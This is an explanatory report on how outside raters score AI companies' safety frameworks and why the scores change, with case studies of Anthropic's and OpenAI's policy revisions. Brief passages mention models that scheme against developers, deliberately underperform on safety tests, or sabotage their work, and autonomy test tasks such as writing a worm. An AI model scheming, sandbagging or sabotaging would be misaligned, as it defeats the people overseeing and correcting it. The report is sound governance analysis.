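# What repeated outside ratings show about changes to AI companies' safety frameworks

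## What the raters measure and why a score can move

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit the catastrophic risks of its models. In most frameworks, the company names a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The company promises to test for that ability and, if a model has it, to add protections before going further, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters on what users can get from it. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not in place.

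METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks include some safeguards on deployment, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

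Five companies' frameworks matter most for the ratings. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a beta version from 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version of the company's policy. In April 2026, Meta replaced its original Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. xAI, which develops the Grok models, started with a draft Risk Management Framework and moved at the end of 2025 to a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it wrote to comply with the California law (xAI, 2025).

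### The three raters

SaferAI is a French AI risk management nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos. Its own researchers do the scoring. In October 2024 it scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave each score a verbal label. TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported a 0 for xAI and the label "very weak" for Meta and the French developer Mistral. The second round, reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), came out on 17 July 2025 and used a new method and a scale from 0 to 100%.

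*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out that newer method and applies it to twelve companies. Its rubric, the criteria, weights and scoring rules that turn evidence into a score, has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency between companies. Scores are low because the criteria borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%, so a change of three or four points is large.

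SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company could earn the marks for defining a threshold clearly even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also make this point.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Max Tegmark chairs, assesses companies much more broadly. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 criteria, which it calls indicators, in six domains covering topics from benchmark results to whistleblower protection. FLI's staff gather evidence from public sources and a company survey. Seven outside experts then give each company letter grades in the domains they know, and FLI averages the grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI keeps the individual grades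 confidential.

Only four of FLI's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. They form one of six domains, and the overall score is a simple average of the domain scores. If every expert marked a company's framework a full letter grade lower, its overall score would fall by only 0.17 points. The framework domain score is therefore much more useful than the overall score for following changes in frameworks.

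AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it on 30 April 2024. It gives companies percentage scores for what they do about extreme risks, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, preparing for models that scheme against their developers, protecting model files from theft, and publishing safety research. Stein-Perlman chose the criteria and the weights and described the scores as "largely judgment calls". When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he again wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One commenter asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

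### Framework versions and rating rounds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that dates every version, and Google DeepMind keeps a dated list on its website. Other companies' histories are harder to reconstruct. For example, the date of Meta's version 1.1 comes from a grading sheet by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

| Date | Framework version | Rating round |
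|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic RSP 1.0 (19th) | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, beta (18th) | |
| April 2024 | | AI Lab Watch, first scorecard (30th) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 (17th) | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic RSP 2.0 (15th) | SaferAI, first ratings |
| December 2024 | | FLI, first edition |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 (4th); xAI drafts (10th and 20th) | |
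| By March 2025 | Meta Frontier AI Framework, first version | |
| March 2025 | Anthropic RSP 2.1 (31st) | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 (15th) | |
| May 2025 | Anthropic RSP 2.2 (14th) | AI Lab Watch, second scorecard (about May) |
| July 2025 | Meta 1.1 (14th) | SaferAI, second ratings (17th); FLI, second edition |
| August 2025 | xAI Risk Management Framework (20th) | |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 (22nd) | AI Lab Watch, last update (15th) |
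| December 2025 | xAI Frontier AI Framework (30th) | FLI, third edition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.0 (24th) | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.1 (2nd) and 3.2 (29th); Meta 2 (8th); Google DeepMind 3.1 (17th) | |
| May 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.3 (26th); OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document (28th) | |
| June 2026 | xAI Frontier AI Framework, revised (30th) | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.4 (8th) | FLI, fourth edition (7th); SaferAI, latest update |

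A rating may not reflect the latest framework available when it is published. FLI stopped collecting evidence for its fourth edition on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't account for xAI's revision of 30 June, which came out a week before they did. Anthropic had issued four versions between FLI's third edition and that cut-off, one a complete rewrite and three with small changes, and a single new grade covers all four. Similarly, SaferAI's paper discusses version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but scores version 2.2, because the assessment had closed.

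### Why a score changes

The obvious reason for a score to move is that the company revised its framework and the rater scored it again, which is called a rescoring. A revision can tighten a commitment, making it more demanding, specific or binding, or loosen it, making it less so. Even small changes in wording can matter. SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", which leaves a company free not to act. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to updating its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to release, through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, the safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's mark for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, partly because of this change.

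One such edit barely changes the total, because each criterion carries little weight. A July grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces part of SaferAI's rubric. Risk identification makes up 25% of the total. Classifying known risks makes up 40% of that, and half of that 40% depends on whether the company covers the risks in the research literature. This criterion is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5% of the total. If a company's score on it drops from 50% to 25%, the total falls by 1.25 points.

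The same sheet shows how a rater can change a score by changing the rubric, even if the document stays the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying the risks they left out. With equal weights, the combined score is 30%. If SaferAI had weighted coverage at 70% and justification at 30%, both companies would have scored 38%. Adding criteria or making the wording of existing ones stricter can also change a score.

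Raters must also decide whether to read only the framework or to include research papers, news reports, company surveys and model cards (the technical reports that accompany a new model). For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. If a rater counts research papers, that work might earn Anthropic marks for finding unknown risks. SaferAI no longer counts such papers, reasoning that an old one may describe an experiment the company has since dropped.

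Scores also depend on who does the grading. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage "partially" addresses a criterion, which earns 25%, or "moderately" addresses it, which earns 50%. There is no mark in between, so a modest revision may add 25 points on a criterion or nothing, depending on who reads it. When one company revised its framework during the assessment, the researchers also rechecked the other companies' marks for consistency, so a rival's edit could in principle shift a company's score. Individual raters matter even more at FLI, because each expert applies a private set of weights. The panel also changed for the fourth edition, when Robert Trager of Oxford joined.

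A company's conduct can change its score even when its framework has not changed. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI mentions this but deducts no points, because it scores frameworks at face value. A rater of actual practice would want to count it. FLI has an indicator for whether a company completed its survey, and 2026 was the first year xAI did not.

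Finally, a rater may round the number to a letter or a label. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, in the third edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade went from C+ to C. Google DeepMind fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, and kept its C. The published grades fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached, and a C+ starts at 2.3. A single expert could cause a drop as small as OpenAI's. If five experts grade a domain and one of them marks a company a full letter lower than before, the domain average falls by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03.

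### Separating the document from the rubric

These causes often act together, and the pair that does most to confuse a comparison over time is the document and the rubric. If a company rewrites its framework and the rater rewrites its criteria between two rounds, the two published scores cannot show which did what. A third score can. Someone has to take the new document and score it under the old rubric. The total change then splits in two:

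total change = (new document − old document, both under the old rubric) + (new rubric − old rubric, both on the new document)

Take some invented numbers. The old document scored 50 under the old rubric. The new document would have scored 40 under that same rubric, and it scores 48 under the new one. Then

48 − 50 = (40 − 50) + (48 − 40)

−2 = −10 + 8

The company loosened its framework enough to lower its score by 10 points, but a more generous rubric raised the score by 8. The public sees a fall of 2 and might reasonably conclude that little has changed.

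The equation always holds, because the 40 is added once and subtracted once, so the fact that it balances is no evidence that the 40 was scored carefully. The change could also be divided by scoring the old document under the new rubric. If the old document got 55, the loosening would come to 7 points (48 − 55) and the effect of changing rubrics to 5. If it got 45, the revision would count as an improvement of 3 points. In that case the two rubrics would be rewarding different things, and the argument would have to be about which of them rewards the right ones.

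The split is also valid only if nothing else changed. If the rater changed its graders or its scope of evidence along with the rubric, the 8 includes those effects too, and separating them would require scoring the document again with only one thing changed.

The simplest remedy is for the rater to score the new document under both the old and new rubrics in the round when it switches, and to publish both results. Otherwise, outsiders could do this themselves if the rater published every version of the rubric with its criteria, weights and scoring rules; the exact version of each framework it read and any other evidence it counted; and a score for each criterion with the passage and reasoning behind it. Outsiders would have their own idea of what "partially addressed" means, so before trusting their score for the new document, they would do well to check that they can reproduce the published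 score for the old one.

SaferAI's 2025 rating comes close to meeting this standard. Stelling and colleagues published their weights, along with a score, quotations and reasons for all 780 pairings of company and criterion, so a reader could apply the 2025 rubric to a framework written later. FLI publishes its evidence at length and says it has kept its indicators largely stable, but a reader can't reapply its method in the same way, because the experts' weights are unwritten and their individual grades are secret.

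## October 2024: Anthropic's score falls after it rewrites its policy

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Thirteen days later Anthropic, which had ranked first, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0. On 23 October SaferAI lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. This was the first recorded case of an outside rater rescoring a company because it had revised its framework.

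### The first ratings

SaferAI labeled Anthropic's score of 2.2 "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", though still ahead of Meta, Mistral and xAI. According to TIME, the researchers assessed how each company red-teams its models, identifies risks and plans to respond to them. They did not attack any models themselves. TIME first reported that they had, and corrected the article the same day.

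SaferAI marked a company down as much for publishing nothing as for publishing a bad policy. Campos told TIME that xAI scored 0 because it had released almost nothing about risk management. He hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and said SaferAI could then update its grade. So SaferAI planned to rescore companies from the start, although Campos probably didn't expect the first change to be a lower score for the top-rated company.

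The rubric favoured numbers, so a company that replaced a number with a description could expect to lose marks. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI criticised the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because none defined how much risk the company would tolerate, assessed risks even semi-quantitatively, or included a systematic process for identifying them.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

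Both versions of Anthropic's policy sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. All of Anthropic's models were at level 2 at the time. Level 3 requires much stronger protection against theft and misuse. The rewrite changed the criteria for moving a model up to level 3 and how Anthropic would decide whether a model met them.

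| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | Passing half of a set of test tasks triggers level 3 | Similar abilities trigger more testing and faster preparation |
| Automating AI research | An early guess at what level 4 might involve | Triggers at least level 3 security |
| Showing that a model is below a threshold | Tests designed to give early warning | A written case that the model is far enough below |
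| Full evaluation | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Level 3 safeguards | Mostly lists of specific measures | Standards to meet, with examples of measures |
| Outside review of compliance | No commitment | About once a year |

(Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better training methods as well as more computing power.)

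Some of these changes tightened the policy. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it. The company also promised to write a report on the evidence for each decision, seek comments from outside experts, and let staff report breaches anonymously.

Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic dropped a level 2 commitment to guard against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It also added a competitor-contingent clause, a provision that lets a company relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge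 the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic (2023) had taken nearly the opposite position in version 1.0, where a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. That version allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments.

The rewritten policy kept the pause commitment, Anthropic's promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked the necessary security. Anthropic withdrew that promise only in version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

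### SaferAI's two examples

SaferAI complained that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with general descriptions and was asking outsiders to trust it on the details. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience. It gave two examples, one about autonomy and one about security.

In version 1.0, a model reached level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on five tasks in an appendix. Each task was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. Three of the tasks were to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that stole users' access keys, write a worm that would spread to badly protected machines, and fine-tune an open model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was. The other two were to break into a flawed web service and add a feature to open-source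 software.

SaferAI contrasted this with a threshold from version 2.0, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic did quantify dramatic acceleration. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth within one year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. But no test can measure this directly, so Anthropic would have to estimate it from trends, and the 35-fold figure includes an informal guess about improvements made after training.

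The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the two thresholds describe different abilities. Version 2.0 actually replaced the 50% test with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The tasks are equally difficult, but the checkpoint has no pass mark, and reaching it commits Anthropic to much less. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause if a model passed the test until level 3 security was in place, unless it concluded that the test had been too sensitive. At the checkpoint, Anthropic only "aims" to have that security or be close to it. This change loosens the policy regardless of whether thresholds should be numerical, and it supports SaferAI's case better than SaferAI's own example did.

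The security example is weaker. SaferAI said Anthropic had moved from committing to external reviews of its security to merely expecting them. Version 1.0 does introduce its security measures with the words "We commit", and those for level 2 include "mandatory external reviews". But version 2.0's list for level 2 includes the same phrase. The softer wording, "We expect this to include independent validation", comes from the new standard for level 3.

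SaferAI still had a point, because version 2.0 dropped the rule that made level 3 requirements cumulative. Under version 1.0, a level 3 model also had to meet everything on the level 2 list, including the mandatory reviews. Read strictly, version 2.0 requires outside review for level 2 models but leaves it optional for the more dangerous level 3 models, which Anthropic can hardly have intended. Version 2.0 does describe the checks in more detail, such as an audit of a sample of security controls and regular attacks by well-known outside experts. A rater has to decide whether that added detail matters more than the weaker commitment to reviews.

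### Anthropic's reasons and other readers' reactions

Anthropic defended the rewrite in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The new evaluation process borrowed from safety cases. The policy's changelog lists more practical reasons for the changes. Tests written in advance may miss new risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. Anthropic's best tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one. Evaluating every three months had pushed teams to test frequently instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods.

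Anthropic also reviewed its first year under version 1.0 and published the four lapses it found alongside the new policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it thought were better, although version 1.0 could be read as requiring a policy update first. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to leave the promised safety margin between the test and the real danger. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

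Stein-Perlman, who then ran AI Lab Watch, shared the news in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) and accepted much of SaferAI's conclusion in the discussion that followed. He agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old autonomy threshold, and he thought the level 3 deployment rules had become somewhat weaker. He did not think the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was really weaker, except perhaps for risks from moderately sophisticated groups. He also disagreed with SaferAI's example, that level 3 security was weaker, since both versions were vague. He found the new policy vaguer overall but doubted that the old one had been precise, because the tasks behind the 50% figure seemed to be only illustrations.

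Other readers argued about who now made the decision. One complained that the safeguards now depended on the judgement of Anthropic's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in releasing models, rather than on test results. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made, and that version 1.0 had never fixed its tests fully in advance. The first reader conceded both points but still thought the change was for the worse. In this reader's view, Anthropic had probably relied on its own judgement all along and had now written that into the policy.

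### Whether the lower score was right

The cause of the fall is unusually clear because SaferAI's rubric, then three weeks old, had not changed, and the new policy had been out for only eight days. Under the formula for splitting a score change between document and rubric, the document accounts for the whole 0.3 fall.

However, the new label, "weak", makes the change look bigger than it was. SaferAI reserved "strong" for scores above 4. If its other labels also covered one point each, the line between "weak" and "moderate" was at 2, and a 0.3-point fall from 2.9 would not have changed the label. The 0.3 is also a net figure, so a rater who gave governance more weight might have raised Anthropic's score for the yearly outside review and the anonymous reporting.

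The lower score depends more on SaferAI's view that a measurable threshold is better than a qualitative one. That is doubtful for the 50% test, because Anthropic called the five tasks "placeholders" and warned that they would almost certainly change substantially. The 50% figure also overstated how often a model had to succeed. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. It could therefore have crossed the threshold by succeeding once on each of three tasks and never on the other two, which is three successes in fifty attempts, or 6%.

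With so few tasks, luck would have mattered too. If a model has an independent 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every task, its chance of passing any one task is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 53%, so Anthropic could have tested the same model twice and got opposite results.

A fixed test can also give false reassurance. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, it can score below the threshold, and the company proceeds. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had this kind of gap. A written case can contain the same error, but a reader can ask whether the testers tried hard enough. Under version 2.0, an unconvincing answer should count against the model, so the qualitative standard could in principle be stricter.

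In practice, that depends on who decides whether the answer is convincing. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. Outsiders see a summary. Anthropic could also avoid the restrictions under version 1.0 by declaring a test "overly conservative" after a model had passed it. But it would then have had to write new tests and publish a revised policy, with the board's approval, before training could continue.

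The best argument for SaferAI's position is that a company that departs from a written number leaves evidence that it did so, even if the number is a poor measure of danger, as the 50% figure was. Anthropic's own review shows this. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because version 1.0 set a three-month deadline, and its change of autonomy tasks counted as a possible lapse because version 1.0 had listed the tasks. Under version 2.0, the company can replace one set of tests with another without breaking a rule.

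Later events mostly support SaferAI. In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two, making the automation of entry-level research a separate threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that being confident of this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". SaferAI had warned of a similar problem sixteen months earlier. But Anthropic did not rely on those assessments alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

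A threshold can also be unclear even when it includes a number. By version 3.0, Anthropic was describing dramatic acceleration as fitting two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic had to specify that it meant the pace of improvement.

A company could use both kinds of threshold by naming a test that always triggers stronger safeguards when a model passes it, and requiring a written case for any model that fails. Version 2.0 requires the written case but names no such test. On that view, SaferAI was right to mark Anthropic down for removing the pass mark, even though the pass mark was a bad one.

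## The raters rebuild their scorecards in 2025

SaferAI could quantify the effect of Anthropic's rewrite because it scored both versions against the same criteria, three weeks apart. Its next ratings, on 17 July 2025, don't allow that comparison because SaferAI had written a new rubric and narrowed the evidence it counted. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published new frameworks. Stein-Perlman had replaced the AI Lab Watch scorecard in May, too. Journalists still reported which companies had risen and which had fallen.

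### SaferAI's new rubric

The 65 criteria describe an ideal sequence of decisions. A company works out what could go wrong and how much risk it will accept. It then picks warning signs, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and sets a target that its safeguards must meet if each sign appears. For example, the safeguards might have to block more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help. If a warning sign appears and the company can't meet the target, it stops development until it can. The governance criteria cover who makes these decisions and who checks them. No company came close to this ideal, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse.

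A researcher can give each criterion one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wanted to distinguish a topic a company ignores from one it mentions in passing. SaferAI thought finer distinctions in the middle would be unreliable.

Meta's score for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, shows how the marks add up. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier version of their paper, gave Meta 75% for describing the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It got 10% for hoping that researchers would find better ways to quantify risk, and 0% for an actual number. The three marks count equally, so they average 28%. They make up 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other 20% is for how the company chose its tolerance, and Meta got nothing for that, which leaves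 22%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis group, and that group is a quarter of the total:

22 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9

Risk tolerance contributes about 2 of Meta's 22 points. All twelve companies scored 0% on stating their risk tolerance as an actual number. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%, so a low score partly reflects practices that no company has adopted yet.

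For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the better of two marks instead of averaging them. A company that doesn't evaluate its models rigorously can still earn full marks if it has outsiders do so.

SaferAI has no fixed penalty for discretionary language. Instead, the researcher lowers the mark on whichever criterion the wording weakens. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 both describe outside checks on their safeguards against misuse, but neither has to carry them out, and each got 25%. The penalty can be mild. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was serious enough, and Stelling and colleagues gave its pause commitment 50%, the same score as OpenAI, which commits to halting development at its highest thresholds.

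### One document instead of many

SaferAI counted frameworks, model cards, research papers and other public documents in 2024, but only frameworks in 2025. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. Large companies publish more than small ones, so counting everything would favour them. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper or model card records what a company did on one occasion. Model cards also vary so much in depth, even within one company, that they are hard to score systematically.

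The second reason matters most for anyone following changes. A company can withdraw a promise by editing its framework, and a rater who reads only the framework will notice.

The argument about company size is less convincing. Scoring only the framework favours companies that put everything into that one document. Amazon got the highest mark for protecting its models against theft, 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. A company could raise its score by copying text from its other publications into its framework, without doing anything new. The copied text would still matter, because under California's law a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

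A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the ratings did not account for all of the company's safety efforts. Campos agreed that the company did some good safety research, but said its policies contained few solid commitments. The dispute was mainly about whether the ratings should count research.

The narrower scope also removed some companies from the ratings. Stelling and colleagues left out Mistral, which SaferAI had rated "very weak" in 2024, because it still had not published a framework. A company without a published framework now gets no score, which looks better than the 0 xAI got in 2024.

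### Who rose and who fell

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 out of 5 | 35% | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | Version 2 |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | First framework |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | Version 2.0 |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | First drafts |

Meta also issued version 1.1 on 14 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), but that was probably too late to affect the ratings, which came out three days later.

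TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in October 2024, and that Meta and xAI had improved the most. Semafor wrote that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round. It also said, incorrectly, that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" both times. TIME mentioned that the method had become more detailed and that this explained some of the differences.

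TIME gave Meta's October score as 14%, so someone had apparently converted the old scores to percentages. Converted the same way, Anthropic's 1.9 out of 5 becomes 38%, and the company seems to have lost 3 percentage points by July. It seems to have lost 9 points from its original score of 2.2, or 44%, but 6 of those came in October 2024, when SaferAI rescored the company for version 2.0.

Neither comparison is valid. Converting the scores puts them on the same numerical range, but they still measure different things. The 2024 score included credit for research and model cards, and the topics differed too. TIME's description of the 2024 assessment does not mention governance, which made up a quarter of the total in 2025 and was Anthropic's best group, at 49%. Without it, the company's average would have been about 30%. Including governance therefore raised Anthropic's score by about 5 points,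 more than the apparent 3-point fall.

SaferAI's marks also moved by about that much when neither the framework nor the rubric had changed. OpenAI's mark for covering known risks rose from 50% in the July grading sheet to 75% in the paper, which came out later that year. Its mark for justifying omissions rose from 10% to 50%. At the same weights, these increases would add more than 3 points to the total. OpenAI's total was still 33%, so SaferAI must have lowered other marks enough to roughly offset them.

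We can't tell whether Anthropic's policy got better or worse by SaferAI's standards without a score for version 2.0 under the new rubric or version 2.2 under the old one. Anthropic did loosen the policy in at least one way. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, it removed its commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. Campos called this "very bad process". SaferAI was scoring only the document, so the weaker commitment could have lowered the score, but the timing of the change could not.

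The same applies to Google DeepMind. TIME reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, which Campos called an "egregious failure". A method that takes frameworks at face value could not have lowered the company's score for this. Version 2.0 of its framework might have raised or lowered the score. But SaferAI had also stopped counting the company's research, and Campos's explanation of the low score suggests that this mattered more.

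The gains by Meta and xAI are much easier to interpret. Neither company had a framework in October 2024. Under the new rubric, a company with no framework would score 0% on every criterion, because there would be nothing to mark. That supplies the missing third score. For Meta, the change splits like this:

22 − 14 = (22 − 0) + (0 − 14)

8 = 22 − 14

Meta's first framework scored 22 points under the new rubric. The reported gain of 8 points understates how much the framework added, because the new method also removed the 14 points Meta had earned for its other publications. The 14 comes from the old scale and isn't reliable as a percentage, but the 22 doesn't depend on it. xAI started at 0 under both methods, so all 18 of its points came from its draft. These are the only two changes between the rounds that can be attributed to the documents with any confidence.

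Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is also real, since SaferAI scored both companies under the same rubric, but it is small. In the paper, where both still had their July totals, Meta scored 30% for risk analysis and Google DeepMind 18%. That put Meta 3 points ahead in the total, though Google DeepMind made up about 1 point in other categories. About 1.5 of the 3 points came from a single criterion, on which Meta scored 75% and Google DeepMind 10%, because Meta had described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud, while Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

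The frameworks' wording is better evidence of a trend than the converted scores. Stelling and colleagues reported that, since the first ratings, several leading companies had weakened clear commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate". They also found more clauses that make commitments depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check these claims by comparing the old and new documents.

### OpenAI drops its search for unknown risks

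One of the clearest losses was in OpenAI's framework. In the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI promised a "workstream" to look for kinds of risk missing from its list. It called these "unknown unknowns" and acknowledged that the list was almost certainly incomplete. Version 2, released in April 2025, no longer included the workstream.

OpenAI instead set five conditions for adding a danger to its main list of those it tracks most closely. OpenAI must be able to explain how AI could cause the harm and to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers it is still studying, such as models that deliberately do badly on safety tests.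 It promises to review the main list periodically or when it learns something significant. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

Nobody can apply these conditions to a risk they haven't thought of. A review of the list may add a danger after someone has noticed it, but the purpose of the old workstream was to find such dangers. SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for identifying unknown risks, and no other company scored above 10%.

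Even so, the loss can't have changed OpenAI's total by much. A company's own search for unknown risks counts for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70, or 3.5% of the total. If SaferAI had given the old workstream 50%, a generous mark for a promise with so little detail, it would have added 1.75 points to OpenAI's total. The revision may also have gained OpenAI some points, because the five conditions help explain why it leaves certain risks out. Its mark for justifying such omissions contributed 0.5 points on the July sheet and 2.5 in the paper. The revision could have raised or lowered OpenAI's score for risk identification, depending on which mark is right and what the beta version would have received.

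Other readers disagreed about whether OpenAI had lost anything by dropping its category for unknown risks. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the change, arguing that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI would now deal with unknown risks by revising the framework once they became known. It argued that the old category was meant to make OpenAI take such risks seriously before anyone had identified them.

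The first review made a similar argument about audits. In the beta version, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In version 2, OpenAI offers outside testing only if it decides a release warrants it. The reviewer thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise too, and called the new wording "weaker but more honest".

If that is right, OpenAI's practice may not have changed. SaferAI would still be correct to lower the mark, because it rates what a company has promised. The old wording had some value even if OpenAI was ignoring it, since outsiders could ask what the workstream had found or who had done the audit.

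### AI Lab Watch starts again

Stein-Perlman built the first AI Lab Watch scorecard without funding or an institution behind him. He had hoped it would attract public attention, but by its launch in 2024 he mainly wanted feedback on whether to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than the other companies. Some readers thought Google had better security than either, and Stein-Perlman agreed, but he hadn't found a way to measure this from public information. Another reader complained that the "deployment" category seemed to penalise companies for releasing their models openly.

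In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard. He wrote in his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that he had redone the content "from scratch". The scores below are those AI Lab Watch showed on 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
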